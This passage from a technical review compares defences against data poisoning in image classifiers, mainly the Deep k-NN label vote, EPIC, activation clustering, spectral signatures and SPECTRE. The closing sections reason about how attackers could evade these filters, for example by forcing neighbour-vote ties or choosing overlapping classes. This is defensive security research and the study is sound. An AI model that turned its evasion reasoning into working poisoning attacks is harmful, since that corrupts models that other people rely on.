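Two papers from one group at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested the Deep k-NN vote itself and found that it hardly helped. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) used 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. Deep k-NN lowered the attack success rate from 25% to 21%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) trained for longer on 20 datasets with ε = 16, and the attack succeeded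 in 75% of trials both with and without Deep k-NN.

The feature extractor may partly explain the poorer results. Liu and colleagues describe filters of this kind as training a model on the poisoned data, filtering the data and then training again. If they ran Deep k-NN this way, its feature extractor had already been trained on the poisons, unlike the extractors in the first experiments.

### More poisons than frogs

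The vote is most likely to work in transfer learning with a frozen extractor. De Gaspari and colleagues tested it in that setting in 2024, using the 500-image training set from the worked example, with ship poisons and frog targets. They used Peri and colleagues' code but do not state the value of k. They counted only attacks that succeeded without a defence, and averaged the results over perturbation budgets from 10 to 30.

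Deep k-NN cut the success rate of feature collision attacks from 100% to 8.4%, averaged over four network designs. Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in 66.1% of cases and gradient matching in 47.7%. Results differed widely between designs. For example, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 99% of cases on ResNet-50 but 30% on MobileNetV2, a smaller network.

The attacker's budget was 14% of the dataset, or 70 poisons if that is a share of the 500 images, while there were only 50 frogs. This exceeds the ceiling described earlier, beyond which no choice of k works reliably. Bullseye poisons tend to lie close together, so the vote-counting argument predicts a high failure rate. De Gaspari and colleagues also found that the vote generally worked with fewer poisons.

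Feature collision poisons were probably easier to remove because they were more scattered. When De Gaspari and colleagues plotted the poisons using statistics from several layers of the network, the feature collision poisons formed small, separate groups, some far from the frogs.

A repeat of the test used an extractor trained on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes but partly different pictures. With ResNet-18, the success rates were 28% for feature collision (16% with the original extractor), 82% for Bullseye Polytope (originally 96%) and 36% for gradient matching (originally 48%). The test therefore fails with both extractors, but only when the poisons outnumber the frogs, which would be much harder to arrange in classes of 5,000.

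### Five hundred poisons in the full training set

In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (2024), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 500 of them poisoned, with ε = 16. They ran each attack 100 times on randomly chosen classes. Against gradient matching, Deep k-NN removed 31 poisons and 464 clean images. Against Bullseye Polytope in transfer learning, it removed 431 poisons and 63 clean images.

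Hong and colleagues write that Deep k-NN "fails to remove most poisoning samples". Their results support this for gradient matching, but Deep k-NN found 86% of the Bullseye Polytope poisons. Unexpectedly, the attack with more poisons left succeeded less often. Gradient matching's success rate fell from 65% to 3% with 469 poisons remaining, while Bullseye Polytope's fell from 100% to 25% with only 69 remaining.

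They set k to 500 and describe this as the best setting from the original study, but Peri and colleagues' recommended range would be 5,000 to 10,000 for classes of this size. If 500 poisons formed a tight group, k would have to be at least 999 for clean samples to outvote them. The vote still found most of the Bullseye poisons at k = 500, so the poisons cannot all have been each other's nearest neighbours.

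The counts also look odd. The poisons and clean images removed add up to 495 in one experiment and 494 in the other, almost exactly the number of poisons in the dataset, even though a label vote has no fixed number of images to remove. The figure given for clean images removed may be the number of poisons that the vote missed, in which case the number of clean images removed is unknown. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to rely on the figure of 464.

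The most detailed comparison is by Han and colleagues (2026). They tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 at three perturbation budgets, again with 500 poisons, and set k to the class size of 5,000. They trained the victim model by transfer learning for feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, and from scratch for gradient matching. The table shows averages over 20 trials with different targets and poisons.

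| Attack | ε | Poisons removed (of 500) | Clean share of removed images | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Deep k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8 | 34.0 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Feature collision | 16 | 85.4 | 69% | 25% | 10% |
| Feature collision | 22 | 115.2 | 62% | 35% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 8 | 64.5 | 74% | 100% | 20% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 16 | 175.6 | 52% | 100% | 0% |
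| Bullseye Polytope | 22 | 219.2 | 46% | 95% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | 8 | 19.0 | 91% | 75% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | 16 | 39.0 | 83% | 95% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | 22 | 56.4 | 77% | 100% | 5% |

Recall was between 4% and 44%, compared with 99.9% in the first feature collision experiment. Yet the attacks rarely succeeded afterwards.

With only 20 trials per row, some of these differences could easily be due to chance. For example, feature collision at ε = 8 succeeded in three trials without a defence and in none with one. Over all three budgets, it succeeded in 15 of 60 trials without a defence and in 4 of 60 with Deep k-NN, which is better evidence of an effect. The drops for Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching are far too large to be due to chance.

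Han and colleagues also ran Bullseye Polytope on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. This time they trained the victim model from scratch and used 250 poisons with ε = 8. On average, deep k-NN removed 77.7 poisons and about 143 clean images. The attack success rate fell from 30% to 20%, or from six successful attacks to four, which is no evidence that the defence helped. Accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.8%.

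### Why the vote missed so many poisons

Han and colleagues' k was easily large enough, so something else must explain the low recall. Contaminated features are an unlikely cause. Han and colleagues do not name the feature extractor they used for Deep k-NN, but it was probably a single one that had never been trained on the poisons. In all nine CIFAR-10 settings, the vote removed between 186 and 188 clean images on average, and extractors trained separately on each poisoned dataset would be unlikely to give such steady numbers. As in the first feature collision experiment, the extractor had almost certainly been trained on the clean images with their labels, since only 0.4% of them failed the vote.

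The number of poisons found roughly tripled for each of the three attacks when the perturbation budget rose from ε = 8 to ε = 22. The most likely reason, as suggested earlier, is that a poison with a small budget often cannot move far enough in feature space to leave its own class. The original feature collision attack set no limit on the perturbation.

Still, this can't be the whole explanation. The vote found all the convex polytope poisons in the first experiments, where the limit was ε = 25.5, but just 44% of the Bullseye Polytope poisons at the slightly lower limit of ε = 22. Gupta and colleagues had counted only successful attacks, but that makes little difference here because Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95% of trials.

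The choice of classes may matter more. The convex polytope experiment used only ships and frogs, while Han and colleagues used a different pair of images in each trial. Their results varied widely between trials. For feature collision at ε = 8, for example, the average was 34 poisons and the standard deviation was 33. The vote is less reliable when the two classes overlap, and some targets are probably much easier to reach than others.

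Another difference is the number of poisons that share the work. Five poisons have to lie very close to a target to affect it, but 500 may succeed without going so far. An invented example with two features shows how this could happen. The first feature separates frogs from ships, and the second measures something peculiar to the target, such as an odd background:

- clean frogs lie at (0, 0) and clean ships at (10, 0)
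- the target, a frog, lies at (2, 7)
- all the poisons, labelled "ship", lie at (6, 7)

Before the attack, the best boundary runs halfway between the classes, where the first feature equals 5. The target's first feature is 2, so the classifier correctly classifies it as a frog. Each poison is about 8.1 units from the ships and 9.2 from the frogs. With 500 poisons, 4,500 clean ships and k = 5,000, each poison's nearest neighbours are the 499 other poisons, all the clean ships and a single frog, so every poison passes the test.

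With the poisons in the training set, the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two labels is

$$7a + 4b = 35,$$

where a and b are the two features. The expression on the left is 70 for the ships and for the poisons, and 0 for the frogs. For the target it is 7 × 2 + 4 × 7 = 42, so the target is now on the ships' side. The classifier has learned that the odd background is a sign of a ship, and no poison had to leave its own neighbourhood.

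None of these studies tested whether real poisons work this way. If they do, that would explain how Bullseye Polytope at ε = 8 could succeed in every trial although the vote detected only 13% of its poisons.

The two studies' results at ε = 16 conflict, and the reason is unknown. Hong and colleagues found 431 Bullseye poisons with k = 500, while Han and colleagues found 176 with k = 5,000, although both took their attack settings from the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues. The studies may have used different feature extractors, but Hong and colleagues say only that they used the "latent representations" of the training data.

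### Why an attack can fail when most of its poisons remain

One possible reason is that most of the poisons do nothing. Yang and colleagues trained on different combinations of poisons to find the smallest group that makes an attack work. With gradient matching in from-scratch training, this group, which they call the effective poisons, was about 8% of the total, or 40 out of 500. Their explanation is that a poison has to match a gradient with a huge number of entries, and only a few starting images allow this within the perturbation budget.

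If the vote removes mainly effective poisons, finding 19 or 39 of them could be enough. Results from Han and colleagues give some evidence for this. They also tested Meta-Sift, Zeng and colleagues' method for picking out clean data, as a filter that removes the 1,000 most suspicious images. Against gradient matching at ε = 22, Meta-Sift removed 59 poisons on average and Deep k-NN removed 56. The attack then succeeded in 60% of trials with Meta-Sift but in only 5% with Deep k-NN. If the victim trained in the same way both times, which poisons were removed must matter.

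Yang and colleagues' own pictures make it less clear that the k-nearest-neighbour vote would find the effective poisons. During training, these poisons were sometimes among the ships, sometimes among the frogs and sometimes on the border between them. The vote would miss those among the ships because their labels would match their neighbours' labels.

Alternatively, something besides the filter may have weakened the attack. This table compares gradient matching results before and after Deep k-NN for models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

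| Study | ε | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 8 | 25% → 21% | 92.5% → 91.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 16 | 75% → 75% | 93.5% → 93.7% |
| Hong and colleagues | 16 | 65% → 3% | 92.3% → 86.3% |
| Han and colleagues | 8 | 75% → 10% | 94.9% → 89.7% |
| Han and colleagues | 16 | 95% → 10% | 94.9% → 90.1% |
| Han and colleagues | 22 | 100% → 5% | 94.9% → 89.9% |

The attack failed only in the studies where accuracy also fell by about five or six percentage points. Removing a few hundred of 50,000 images should not lower accuracy nearly that much. In Han and colleagues' experiments, Deep k-NN removed less than 0.5% of the data.

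The Tiny ImageNet results support the same conclusion. Deep k-NN removed 0.2% of the images and another defence removed 40%, but the two models had almost the same accuracy (55.8% and 55.7%). SAGE, the method Han and colleagues propose, removed nearly as many images as Deep k-NN and lost no accuracy. The lost accuracy therefore probably comes from a difference in how the victim model was trained after filtering.

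Such a difference can weaken an attack without removing any poisons. Yang and colleagues trained undefended models on the same gradient matching datasets for either 40 or 200 passes through the data. The attack succeeded in 25% of cases after 40 passes and 45% after 200, while accuracy rose from 92.5% to 95.0%. A defended model that has learned less from its data overall may also have learned less from the poisons.

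The transfer learning results are harder to explain this way, because accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the undefended model's. Bullseye Polytope's success rate still fell from 95–100% to 0–20%, even though more than half of the poisons remained. A shortage of effective poisons can't explain the drop either, since Yang and colleagues found that about 90% of the Bullseye poisons were effective in transfer learning. In Aghakhani and colleagues' smaller experiments, removing some of the poisons helped little.

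One difference from losing poisons at random is that the vote takes away the ones that have crossed furthest into the frogs' region. Suppose that all the remaining poisons lie on the ships' side of the boundary that the classifier would have learned from clean data. That boundary already gives every remaining poison the right label and the target too, so training no longer has to move it. (The example with the odd background shows that training may move it anyway, to get a wider margin.)

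This idea fits Han and colleagues' results but not those of Hong and colleagues, in which one attack in four still succeeded with 69 surviving poisons. Meta-Sift's results are also hard to reconcile with the idea, because the method removed only 70 to 105 of the Bullseye poisons and the attack success rate still fell to between 25% and 40%. Some of the drop may therefore come from retraining here too.

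An experimenter could separate these explanations with a simple control: removing the same number of poisons and clean images at random, retraining the victim in the same way and counting how often the attack succeeds. Gupta and colleagues included random removal in the first experiments, but Han and colleagues did not report such a control. Geiping and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million images, by removing a random half of the training data, including poisons. Gradient matching still succeeded in all five runs, so losing poisons at random is probably not enough to stop it.

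### EPIC, a filter that works during training

Yang and colleagues designed EPIC, the defence that removed 40% of Tiny ImageNet, to find the effective poisons. It needs no extractor trained on clean data. After the network has trained for a while, EPIC compares the gradients of the examples within each class and picks a set to represent the class, usually 10% to 30% of it. It assigns every other example to the representative with the most similar gradient. If a representative has no other examples assigned to it, EPIC treats it as isolated and drops it. Training then continues, and EPIC repeats the procedure every few passes through the data.

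EPIC is based on the idea that each effective poison has to move from its own starting image towards the target's gradient, so it ends up unlike both the other ships and the other poisons. EPIC therefore looks for examples that are far from everything else in their own class, rather than close to the wrong class as in deep k-NN.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, EPIC lowered the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1%, but accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. In transfer learning on the full CIFAR-10 training set, it lowered the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy. In their runs, training took 15 minutes without a defence, about 20 minutes with EPIC and almost two and a half hours with Deep k-NN.

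Later tests confirm that attacks on CIFAR-10 seldom succeed against EPIC, but they also show that it discards a lot of data. In Han and colleagues' transfer learning experiments, EPIC removed about 9,200 of the 50,000 images, including 75% to 96% of the poisons. Accuracy hardly changed, and the attacks succeeded about as rarely as with Deep k-NN. Against gradient matching, EPIC removed around 20,000 images, or 40% of the training set, but fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons, whereas removing the same number of images at random would have taken out about 200.

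The attack still succeeded in only 5% to 10% of trials. Perhaps the few poisons that EPIC removed were the effective ones, as Yang and colleagues would expect. But EPIC's accuracy was also about seven percentage points below the undefended model's, so the same doubt about retraining applies. On Tiny ImageNet, EPIC removed 87 of the 250 poisons and the attack success rate stayed at 30%.

Defences can reduce accuracy much more when the training set is small. De Gaspari and colleagues found that none of the three attacks succeeded against EPIC on their 500 images, but accuracy fell from 89.5% to at most 73.9%, and to as low as 15.7% with the most aggressive setting. They attribute the difference from the original results to the size of the training set. A user who adapts a network with 50,000 images can do without thousands of them, while a user with 50 images per class has few to spare. In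 the same tests with ResNet-18, deep k-NN kept accuracy above 86%, although it let through many more of the attacks.

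## Does the test find backdoor samples?

The label test can find most backdoor images that carry false labels, provided the feature extractor was not trained on those labels. It probably misses most clean-label ones. The poisons in a triggerless attack have to change the model's output at one point in feature space, the target, whereas backdoor poisons can lie anywhere as long as they teach the network to link a pattern with a label.

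### Why backdoor images form a group

Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning*, use a linear classifier to show how strong the link has to be. Take a frog x and a pattern Δ. The classifier's frog score is $w_{\text{frog}} \cdot x$ and its ship score is $w_{\text{ship}} \cdot x$. Suppose it gives the clean frog the label "frog" and the frog with the pattern the (false) label "ship", each by a margin of at least τ:

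$$(w_{\text{frog}} - w_{\text{ship}}) \cdot x \ge \tau, \qquad (w_{\text{ship}} - w_{\text{frog}}) \cdot (x + \Delta) \ge \tau .$$

Adding the two inequalities gives

$$(w_{\text{ship}} - w_{\text{frog}}) \cdot \Delta \ge 2\tau .$$

The pattern has to cancel the network's higher score for "frog" and then put "ship" ahead by the same margin. A network that has learned this responds very strongly to the pattern, so images that contain it tend to be close together in feature space.

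In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) plotted CIFAR-10 features for one attack with false labels and one clean-label attack. In both cases the backdoor images formed a separate cluster. When the researchers trained the network without labels, the cluster disappeared, and the backdoor images lay close to other images of the class they really show.

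Some backdoor attacks avoid a shared pattern in the training data. In *Sleeper Agent* (2021), the pattern appears in no training image. The attack relies on gradient matching, so the earlier results for that technique are probably a better guide to how well the label test would detect this attack.

### Five hundred images with one pattern

Suppose CIFAR-10 contains 500 backdoor images labelled "ship", and they form a tight group. At k = 50, each image's neighbours are all backdoor images too. The vote is 50 to 0 for "ship", so all 500 pass the test.

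At k = 5,000, each backdoor image's neighbourhood contains the other 499 backdoor images and 4,501 clean ones. If the clean neighbours are all frogs or ships, at least 2,501 of them must be frogs for the test to succeed. With exactly 2,501, "frog" wins by 2,501 votes to 2,499, but with one fewer the vote is tied and the backdoor image stays.

This is harder when the votes are split among many classes. If the clean neighbours are one ship and an even mix of the nine other classes, every class has 500 votes, and the tie again lets the image pass.

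Which images surround the backdoor group depends largely on whether its labels are false. In the mislabelled case, the backdoor images show frogs. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, plotted such an attack on handwritten digits and found that the backdoor images formed their own group, close to clean images of the digits they really showed. With that arrangement, the test should work at k = 5,000 but not at k = 50.

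In the clean-label case, the poisoned images show ships, and their nearest clean images are probably the other 4,500 ships. Each neighbourhood then has 4,999 votes for "ship" and one for something else. Raising k only adds more votes for "ship".

### A measurement on false labels

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing Deep k-NN directly on backdoors. They poisoned 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a small patch and false labels, then trained a feature extractor on the poisoned images without the labels. Their training method, SimCLR, makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to give both copies similar feature vectors. A small patch has little effect on these vectors, so the vector for a patched frog image stays close to those of other frog images.

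They then ran the plurality vote with k set to half the class size. It removed 96.8% of the backdoor images, but also 11% of the clean ones (about 5,400), so only about 15% of the removed images were poisons. In the triggerless experiments, the label test had removed far fewer clean images with extractors trained on clean labels, but a defender may not have clean labels to train on.

The test had high recall but missed about 32 backdoor images, and the attack still succeeded on 68.9% of test images with the patch, down from 98.4%.

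Wang and colleagues solved this by relabelling some of the rejected images instead of deleting them. If the vote for another class is strong enough, the image returns to the training set under that label. The network then trains on patched frogs labelled "frog", which counteracts the remaining poisoned samples. The attack's success rate fell to 4.2%, and accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 94.2% without a defence. Relabelling suits this attack because the poisoned images start with false labels.

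The choice of features mattered a lot here too. With features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, the vote kept only 22% of the clean images, and accuracy fell to 51%.

### Conflicting claims about the label test

A survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describes neighbour checks as "effective against both dirty-label and some clean-label feature-collision attacks". (Dirty-label poisons have false labels.) The only evidence it cites is the paper by Peri and colleagues, who tested two triggerless clean-label attacks and no backdoors. The citation therefore supports the claim about feature collision but not the one about dirty-label attacks.

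Han and colleagues claim nearly the opposite, that Deep k-NN "provides no advantages when labels themselves are manipulated". They reason that the method relies on the labels of the whole training set. But the vote only requires most of the labels in a neighbourhood to be right, and the measurement by Wang and colleagues contradicts the claim fairly clearly, at least for label-free features.

The survey is therefore roughly right about false labels, though for reasons it doesn't give. "Effective" is too strong a word for a filter that leaves the attack with a 68.9% success rate. The survey's claim about clean-label attacks should not be applied to clean-label backdoors. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) could lead readers to make that mistake, because it lists Deep k-NN as a defence against clean-label backdoors even though the two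 attacks it names don't use triggers.

No one seems to have published a count of how many clean-label backdoor images the vote removes, but it might catch some. In the label-consistent attack, a common type, the attacker first makes pictures of ships hard to recognise by distorting them, so the network relies on the pattern instead. An extractor trained on clean data may place some of these distorted ships among other classes, where they would fail the vote.

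### Activation clustering

Methods designed for backdoors look for a split within one class, so they don't need the neighbours' labels to disagree. Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues proposed, starts by training a network on the suspect data. For each class, it takes the last hidden layer's feature vectors, compresses them to about ten numbers each, and divides them into two clusters A and B so as to minimise

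$$\sum_{i \in A} \lVert z_i - m_A \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \in B} \lVert z_i - m_B \rVert^2 ,$$

where $z_i$ is a compressed vector and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the cluster averages. If the backdoor images form a group, one cluster should consist mostly of them.

The procedure always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether the split means anything. Chen and colleagues tried three checks:

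- **Size:** When 15% of a class was poisoned, the split was usually close to 15 and 85%. Clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30 to 70%.
- **Silhouette score:** This measures how much closer the points lie to their own cluster than to the other one. Poisoned classes usually scored higher, but two of them scored only 0.09 and 0.10, within the range of the clean classes.
- **Reclassification:** The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. If more of the images get some other label than get their own, the cluster is probably poisoned.

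They considered reclassification the most reliable. But it detects false labels, so like the neighbour vote, it can miss poisoned images whose labels are correct. A network trained without the clean-label backdoor images would probably still classify most of them as ships, and the cluster would appear clean.

With 10% of the MNIST digits in each class poisoned, the clustering step sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also worked on traffic signs and film reviews, but every attack in these experiments used false labels, and most used an obvious pattern.

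### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image a score instead of dividing the class in two. They also begin with a network trained on the suspect data. For each class, they subtract the average feature vector $\bar\varphi$ and find the direction v in which the vectors vary most. The score of image i is

$$\tau_i = \bigl((\varphi(x_i) - \bar\varphi) \cdot v\bigr)^2 .$$

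The defender removes the highest-scoring images and retrains. The idea is that a group of poisoned images away from the clean ones stretches the class along the line between the two groups, so v should point roughly along that line.

Tran and colleagues proved a condition for this to work. Let s be the share of poisons in the class, let D be the distance between the average clean image and the average poison, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. A cut-off then separates nearly all the poisons from the clean images if

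$$D^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{s} .$$

D must be at least 8.1σ for 500 poisons added to 5,000 clean images, and about 24.6σ for 50 poisons. Small groups are therefore harder to find, whereas in a label vote they are easier to outvote.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class. Usually ten or fewer remained after filtering, and the attack's success rate fell to about the level for a network trained on clean data. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but the success rate fell to 2%. The pattern in that case was a single grey pixel, which is probably harder to learn from a few examples than the patch used by Wang and colleagues.

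The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes 1.5 times that many images from every class. With a limit of 500, it removes 750 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 7,500 in total. At most one in fifteen of the removed images is poisoned.

### SPECTRE

The direction in which a class varies most may have nothing to do with the attack. Suppose that clean ships have a variance of 100 in one feature, perhaps because their backgrounds differ, and a variance of 1 in another. If 10% of the class are poisons shifted by 8 units in the second feature, its variance rises only to

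$$1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 8^2 = 6.76 .$$

The first feature still varies far more, so the spectral score follows the backgrounds and misses the poisons.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by rescaling the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction (whitening). In the example, the variances become 1 and 6.76, and the poisons determine the main direction. The rescaling has to use the spread of the clean images alone, because dividing by the spread of the whole class would make both variances 1 and hide the poisons again. Since the defender doesn't know which images are clean, SPECTRE estimates their average and spread with a statistical method that tolerates a limited share of bad data.

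It then scores each whitened vector $\tilde h_i$ by

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert \tilde\Sigma \rVert_2 - 1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ describes the remaining spread of the whole class. At α = 0, the score depends only on the vector's length. As α grows, it concentrates on the direction with the most spread. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, so that several unusual directions can count at once.

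Hayase and colleagues tested an attack that changes one pixel in pictures of trucks and labels them "deer". With 500 poisons, spectral signatures cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate only fell from 89% to 88%, and with 125 it rose from 63% to 83%, because the filter removed clean deer and left the poisons. SPECTRE reduced the rate to 0.1% or less in all three cases. Clustering left it above 80% each time, even though the researchers specified which of the two clusters to remove images from.

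SPECTRE also did well on label-consistent attacks, removing every poison in nine experiments with 62 to 250 poisons each. Spectral signatures removed all the poisons in two of the experiments and at most 47 in the others. A label vote may be nearly useless against these attacks, so SPECTRE could complement it well. However, SPECTRE needs an estimate of the number of poisons, as spectral signatures do.

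### The methods compared

Wang and colleagues tested activation clustering, spectral signatures and their own relabelling defence against the same four attacks, all of which use false labels. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Pattern | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Neighbour vote with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 98.4% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
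| Blended patch | 99.9% | 1.7% | 49.9% | 4.2% |
| Faint change across the image | 99.9% | 100% | 97.4% | 2.6% |
| Slight warping of the image | 67.6% | 68.9% | 63.5% | 3.6% |

The methods that look within a class failed when the pattern covered the whole image, even though Wang and colleagues specified which class was poisoned. Their explanation is that a network trained on the poisons can place such images among clean images of the poison class, which leaves no separate group to find. Attackers can also aim for this, as *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) shows. The vote avoided the problem because its features came from training without labels, so part of its advantage comes from the feature extractor rather than from counting neighbours.

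Han and colleagues (2026) published the most recent comparison for clean-label backdoors. Each attack planted a pattern in 500 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the poison class. Narcissus uses a pattern optimised to push images strongly towards the poison class. The three Wicked Oddities attacks use existing patterns but choose carefully which images carry them. The table shows average success rates over ten runs.

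| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Wicked-BadNets (patch) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| Wicked-Blended (faint overlay) | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% |
| Wicked-SIG (periodic signal) | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% |

Activation clustering and SPECTRE both stopped most Narcissus attacks, but accuracy fell from 95.2% to about 90%. Han and colleagues trained every model the same way, so the filters probably removed many clean images. On the Wicked attacks, accuracy hardly changed, but activation clustering did not change the attacks' success rate and SPECTRE only partly reduced it. SPECTRE's perfect record on label-consistent attacks therefore does not extend to clean-label backdoors in general. SAGE did better than both methods on all three Wicked attacks.

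They did not run Deep k-NN or plain spectral signatures on any of these four attacks. The vote would probably do badly on Narcissus, because its pattern pushes ship images further towards the "ship" class, so their neighbours should also be labelled "ship". The Wicked attacks are harder to predict. If the chosen images are unusual for their class, some may lie near its edge and fail the vote, but Wang and colleagues' 32 survivors suggest that removing only some of them would not be enough.

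## Can an attacker who knows of the test avoid it?

An attacker who knows of the test can probably avoid it if the victim trains the whole network on the poisoned data. If the feature extractor is frozen, making the poisoned samples pass the test should weaken the attack, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Tests of Deep k-NN so far have used attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

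*TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on another poison filter, notes that once a defence relies on some property of poisons, an attacker can add a constraint that removes that property. A defender should therefore look for properties that the attacker cannot remove without badly weakening the attack. Deep k-NN relies on poisons having neighbours with a different label.

### Evasion against influence

To pass the vote, a poison labelled "ship" needs neighbours labelled "ship". But to change how a classifier labels a target frog, the poison has to affect the region around that frog, where most examples are frogs.

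With a frozen extractor, only the output layer learns, and the influence of one poison is easy to calculate. Let g be the ship score minus the frog score, and let $q_{\text{frog}}(p)$ be the probability of "frog" that the classifier currently gives the poison p. With two classes and no offsets, one training step of size η on the poison changes g at the target t by

$$\Delta g(t) = 2\eta\; q_{\text{frog}}(p)\; \varphi(p)\cdot\varphi(t) .$$

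The poison has a large influence if the classifier misclassifies it as a frog and its features resemble the target's. If two poisons have equal feature products with the target, one that the classifier assigns a 90% probability of being a frog moves the target 90 times as far as one assigned 1%. An image that looks like an ordinary ship has almost no effect, because the classifier already classifies it correctly. Shafahi and colleagues likewise explain that a clean model would misclassify the poison in their collision attack, and that the boundary rotates during retraining to correct this.

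According to Zhu and colleagues, a trained model gives the target the poison's label if the poison is closer to the target than to the class boundary.

The conflict is strong but not absolute, because the vote depends on distance and the influence depends on a dot product. In the earlier example with the odd background, the target is at (2, 7). Its dot product is 20 with an ordinary ship at (10, 0) and 61 with a poison at (6, 7). The poison is also much closer to the boundary than the ship, but its nearest clean neighbours are still ships. An attacker can also use many weak poisons instead of a few strong ones.

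Existing attacks may already benefit from this gap. In tests by Han and colleagues, most Bullseye Polytope poisons passed the vote without any attempt to evade it, and the attack still sometimes succeeded.

### When the whole network trains

If all the weights θ can change, the effect of one small training step is approximately

$$\Delta g(t) \approx -\eta\; \nabla_\theta\, g(t) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(p, \text{ship}) .$$

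This product covers every layer, so a poison can influence the target while its last-layer features stay close to those of other ships, as in gradient matching.

According to *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), updating the feature extractor removes the collision between poison and target, and the attack fails. This fairly describes simple collision attacks, but the attack in *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) needs no collision. It chooses the poisons by simulating a few steps of the victim's training and checking how the target's classification changes.

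They tested it on a pretrained network with all layers trainable, as in Shafahi and colleagues' second experiment. With about 25 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the attack succeeded every time. In a plot of one successful attack with five poisons, the poisons lie away from both the target and its true class. The target itself moved across the decision boundary during training.

Huang and colleagues say that this "may render" neighbourhood tests less effective. Three of them had also worked on Deep k-NN, but the group did not run it on these poisons. The plot shows only two directions of the feature space, so the poisons' nearest neighbours in the full space could differ. Still, the attack seems to avoid the conflict, although it was not designed to. All layers could also learn in the first feature collision experiment, where the vote found almost every poison, so the vote's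 success there probably depended on the attacker's method.

In from-scratch training with 1% of the images poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded in 40% to 90% of trials, depending on the network and the classes, while feature collision never succeeded. Using an outside network for the vote may not help against MetaPoison, because the poisons may still lie near other images of their own class in that network's feature space.

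### What the attacker knows

An attacker who knows the feature extractor φ and the clean data can calculate which poisons will pass the nearest-neighbour vote. Cinà and colleagues report that feature-collision attacks are weaker when the attacker does not know the exact extractor.

Hiding the weights is not enough, though. The convex polytope attacks in the first experiments worked on networks whose weights the attacker did not know. Huang and colleagues' poisons often worked on network designs other than the one used to make them, succeeding in over 70% of trials when made with the strongest design. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, their attack also succeeded in more than 15% of trials on models trained by Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its network and training method.

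An attacker can probably estimate k, since Peri and colleagues published a recommended range. An attacker who relies on adding many poisons can then work out how many, tightly grouped, are enough to force a tie. That number is 26 at k = 50 but 2,501 at k = 5,000, which is about half of a CIFAR-10 class. A large k therefore helps even if the attacker knows it, provided the target's true class is large enough.

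Knowing the clean data may help an attacker most, because the attacker can then look for where the test is weak before choosing a target. For example, the attacker could pick two classes that overlap, such as cats and dogs. A target close to the boundary also helps, since the poisons do not have to move far from their own class.

Attackers may not need to know which defence they face. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) studies models that predict numbers instead of classes. The attacker knew the data and the model but not the defence, and weighed the damage against the risk of detection. The same attack got past several defences, though an attack tailored to a known defence might do more damage.

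### Coordinated poisons against several filters

Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method. The attacker could add 3% poisoned data, with any labels, and wanted to raise a linear classifier's overall error rate. The defender used one of five filters, each of which removed the most unusual 5% of every class:

- distance from the class centroid
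- distance from the centroid along the line between the two classes
- error under a model trained on all the data
- distance from the directions that explain most of the variation
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, whatever its label

The attacker did not know which filter the defender would choose, so the poisons had to get past all of them. The error rate rose from 3% to 24% on spam and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. In tests of one of the three attacks, the error rate rose from 1% to 8% on pictures of dogs and fish but hardly changed on the digits 1 and 7.

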